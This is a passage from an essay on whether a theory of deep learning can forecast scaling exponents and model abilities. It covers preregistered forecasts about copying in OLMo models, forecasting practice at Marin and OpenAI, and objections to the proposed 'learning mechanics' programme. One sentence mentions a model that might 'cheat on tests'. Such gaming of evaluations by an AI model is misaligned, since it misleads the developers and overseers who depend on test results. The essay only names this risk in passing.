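Abilities are even harder to predict, because people define them by meaning. Simon and colleagues invite the reader to write down a formula for distinguishing dogs from cats using pixel values. Nobody can write that formula, or one for explaining a joke. So even with a perfect theory of the loss, forecasters would have to measure how loss relates to each ability.

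Forecasting is easier when researchers can define an ability exactly. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studied copying, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeats what came next. Copying depends on a part of the network that looks back at the previous token. The researchers registered a prediction that this part would develop before the ability, and it did in two families of OLMo models. In the first family, the part appeared by 8 billion training tokens and the ability by 12 billion. In the second, the part appeared by 1 billion and the ability by 21 billion. The part's appearance was therefore a sign that copying would develop, but a poor guide to when. Another registered prediction, about how this sign would compare with a warning based on the loss, failed.

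Training recipes also change before anyone has tested a scaling law properly. Marin changed the data and the length of the text during its largest run. *High-Dimensional Statistics* describes a shift towards training that reuses scarce data, while many scaling theories assume every example is new. These changes help explain why theorists can't forecast the largest models, but not why they have derived so few exponents, since they can keep the recipe fixed in small experiments.

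### Few forecasts before the result

In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before large training runs began and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

Marin has followed this practice most visibly, publishing forecasts for the largest Delphi run and for both of its large mixture-of-experts models. These forecasts were mainly about loss, whereas OpenAI planned to forecast capabilities. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI and its main competitors kept up the practice, because a company can make forecasts without publishing them.

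Theories of the exponent would benefit from the same practice. Liu and Gore explained runs that had already finished, and Cagnetta and colleagues published their predictions together with the measurements. A more convincing test would be to publish the predicted exponent for a new collection of text before another group trains the models.

### Whether a theory will come

The argument over theory is older than large language models. In 2017, the researcher Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied in *Yann Response* that the comparison was like criticising James Watt for not being Carnot. Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, 55 years before Carnot published his theory of heat engines.

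Simon and colleagues argue for a theory they call learning mechanics, which would predict averages, such as the loss, without describing every weight. They are encouraged that quite different systems often behave alike. For example, image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, which suggests that many design details don't matter. The researchers expect a theory to answer ten open questions within a decade, including how to predict scaling exponents.

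Sceptics point out that capable people have looked for such a theory for decades without success. Simon and colleagues reply that large networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick and easy to measure, and that many physicists and mathematicians have joined the search. These are good reasons to expect progress, but they don't show that it will include precise forecasts.

A related objection is that the networks theorists understand are too simple to explain a large language model. Simon and colleagues agree that explaining one will take a long time, but argue that theories of small parts are already useful. They mention rules for scaling hyperparameters, new optimisers and methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. The best-known example, µP, is more impressive as a practical tool than as a success for theory, because it often works under conditions that its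 original derivation doesn't cover.

Others object that people care about a model's behaviour, and that a theory of weights and gradients is too detailed to describe it. Simon and colleagues compare their programme to physics, research on mechanisms inside models to biology, and the study of behaviour to psychology, and they think all three are necessary. This is a reasonable defence, but they concede a lot by making it, because learning mechanics could succeed completely without letting a developer predict whether the next model will cheat on tests. Some critics want a theory of data instead, and Simon and colleagues reply that forecasters need both that and a theory of how networks learn from data.

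The last objection is that AI will work out the theory before people do. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues thought AI was unlikely to suddenly do this alone, and argued that people will need a theory they can understand if they are to oversee AI systems. The objection has become stronger since then, because AI has solved many important open problems in mathematics. But it concerns who will find the theory, and if an AI system derived the scaling exponents, forecasters could use them just as well as if people had.
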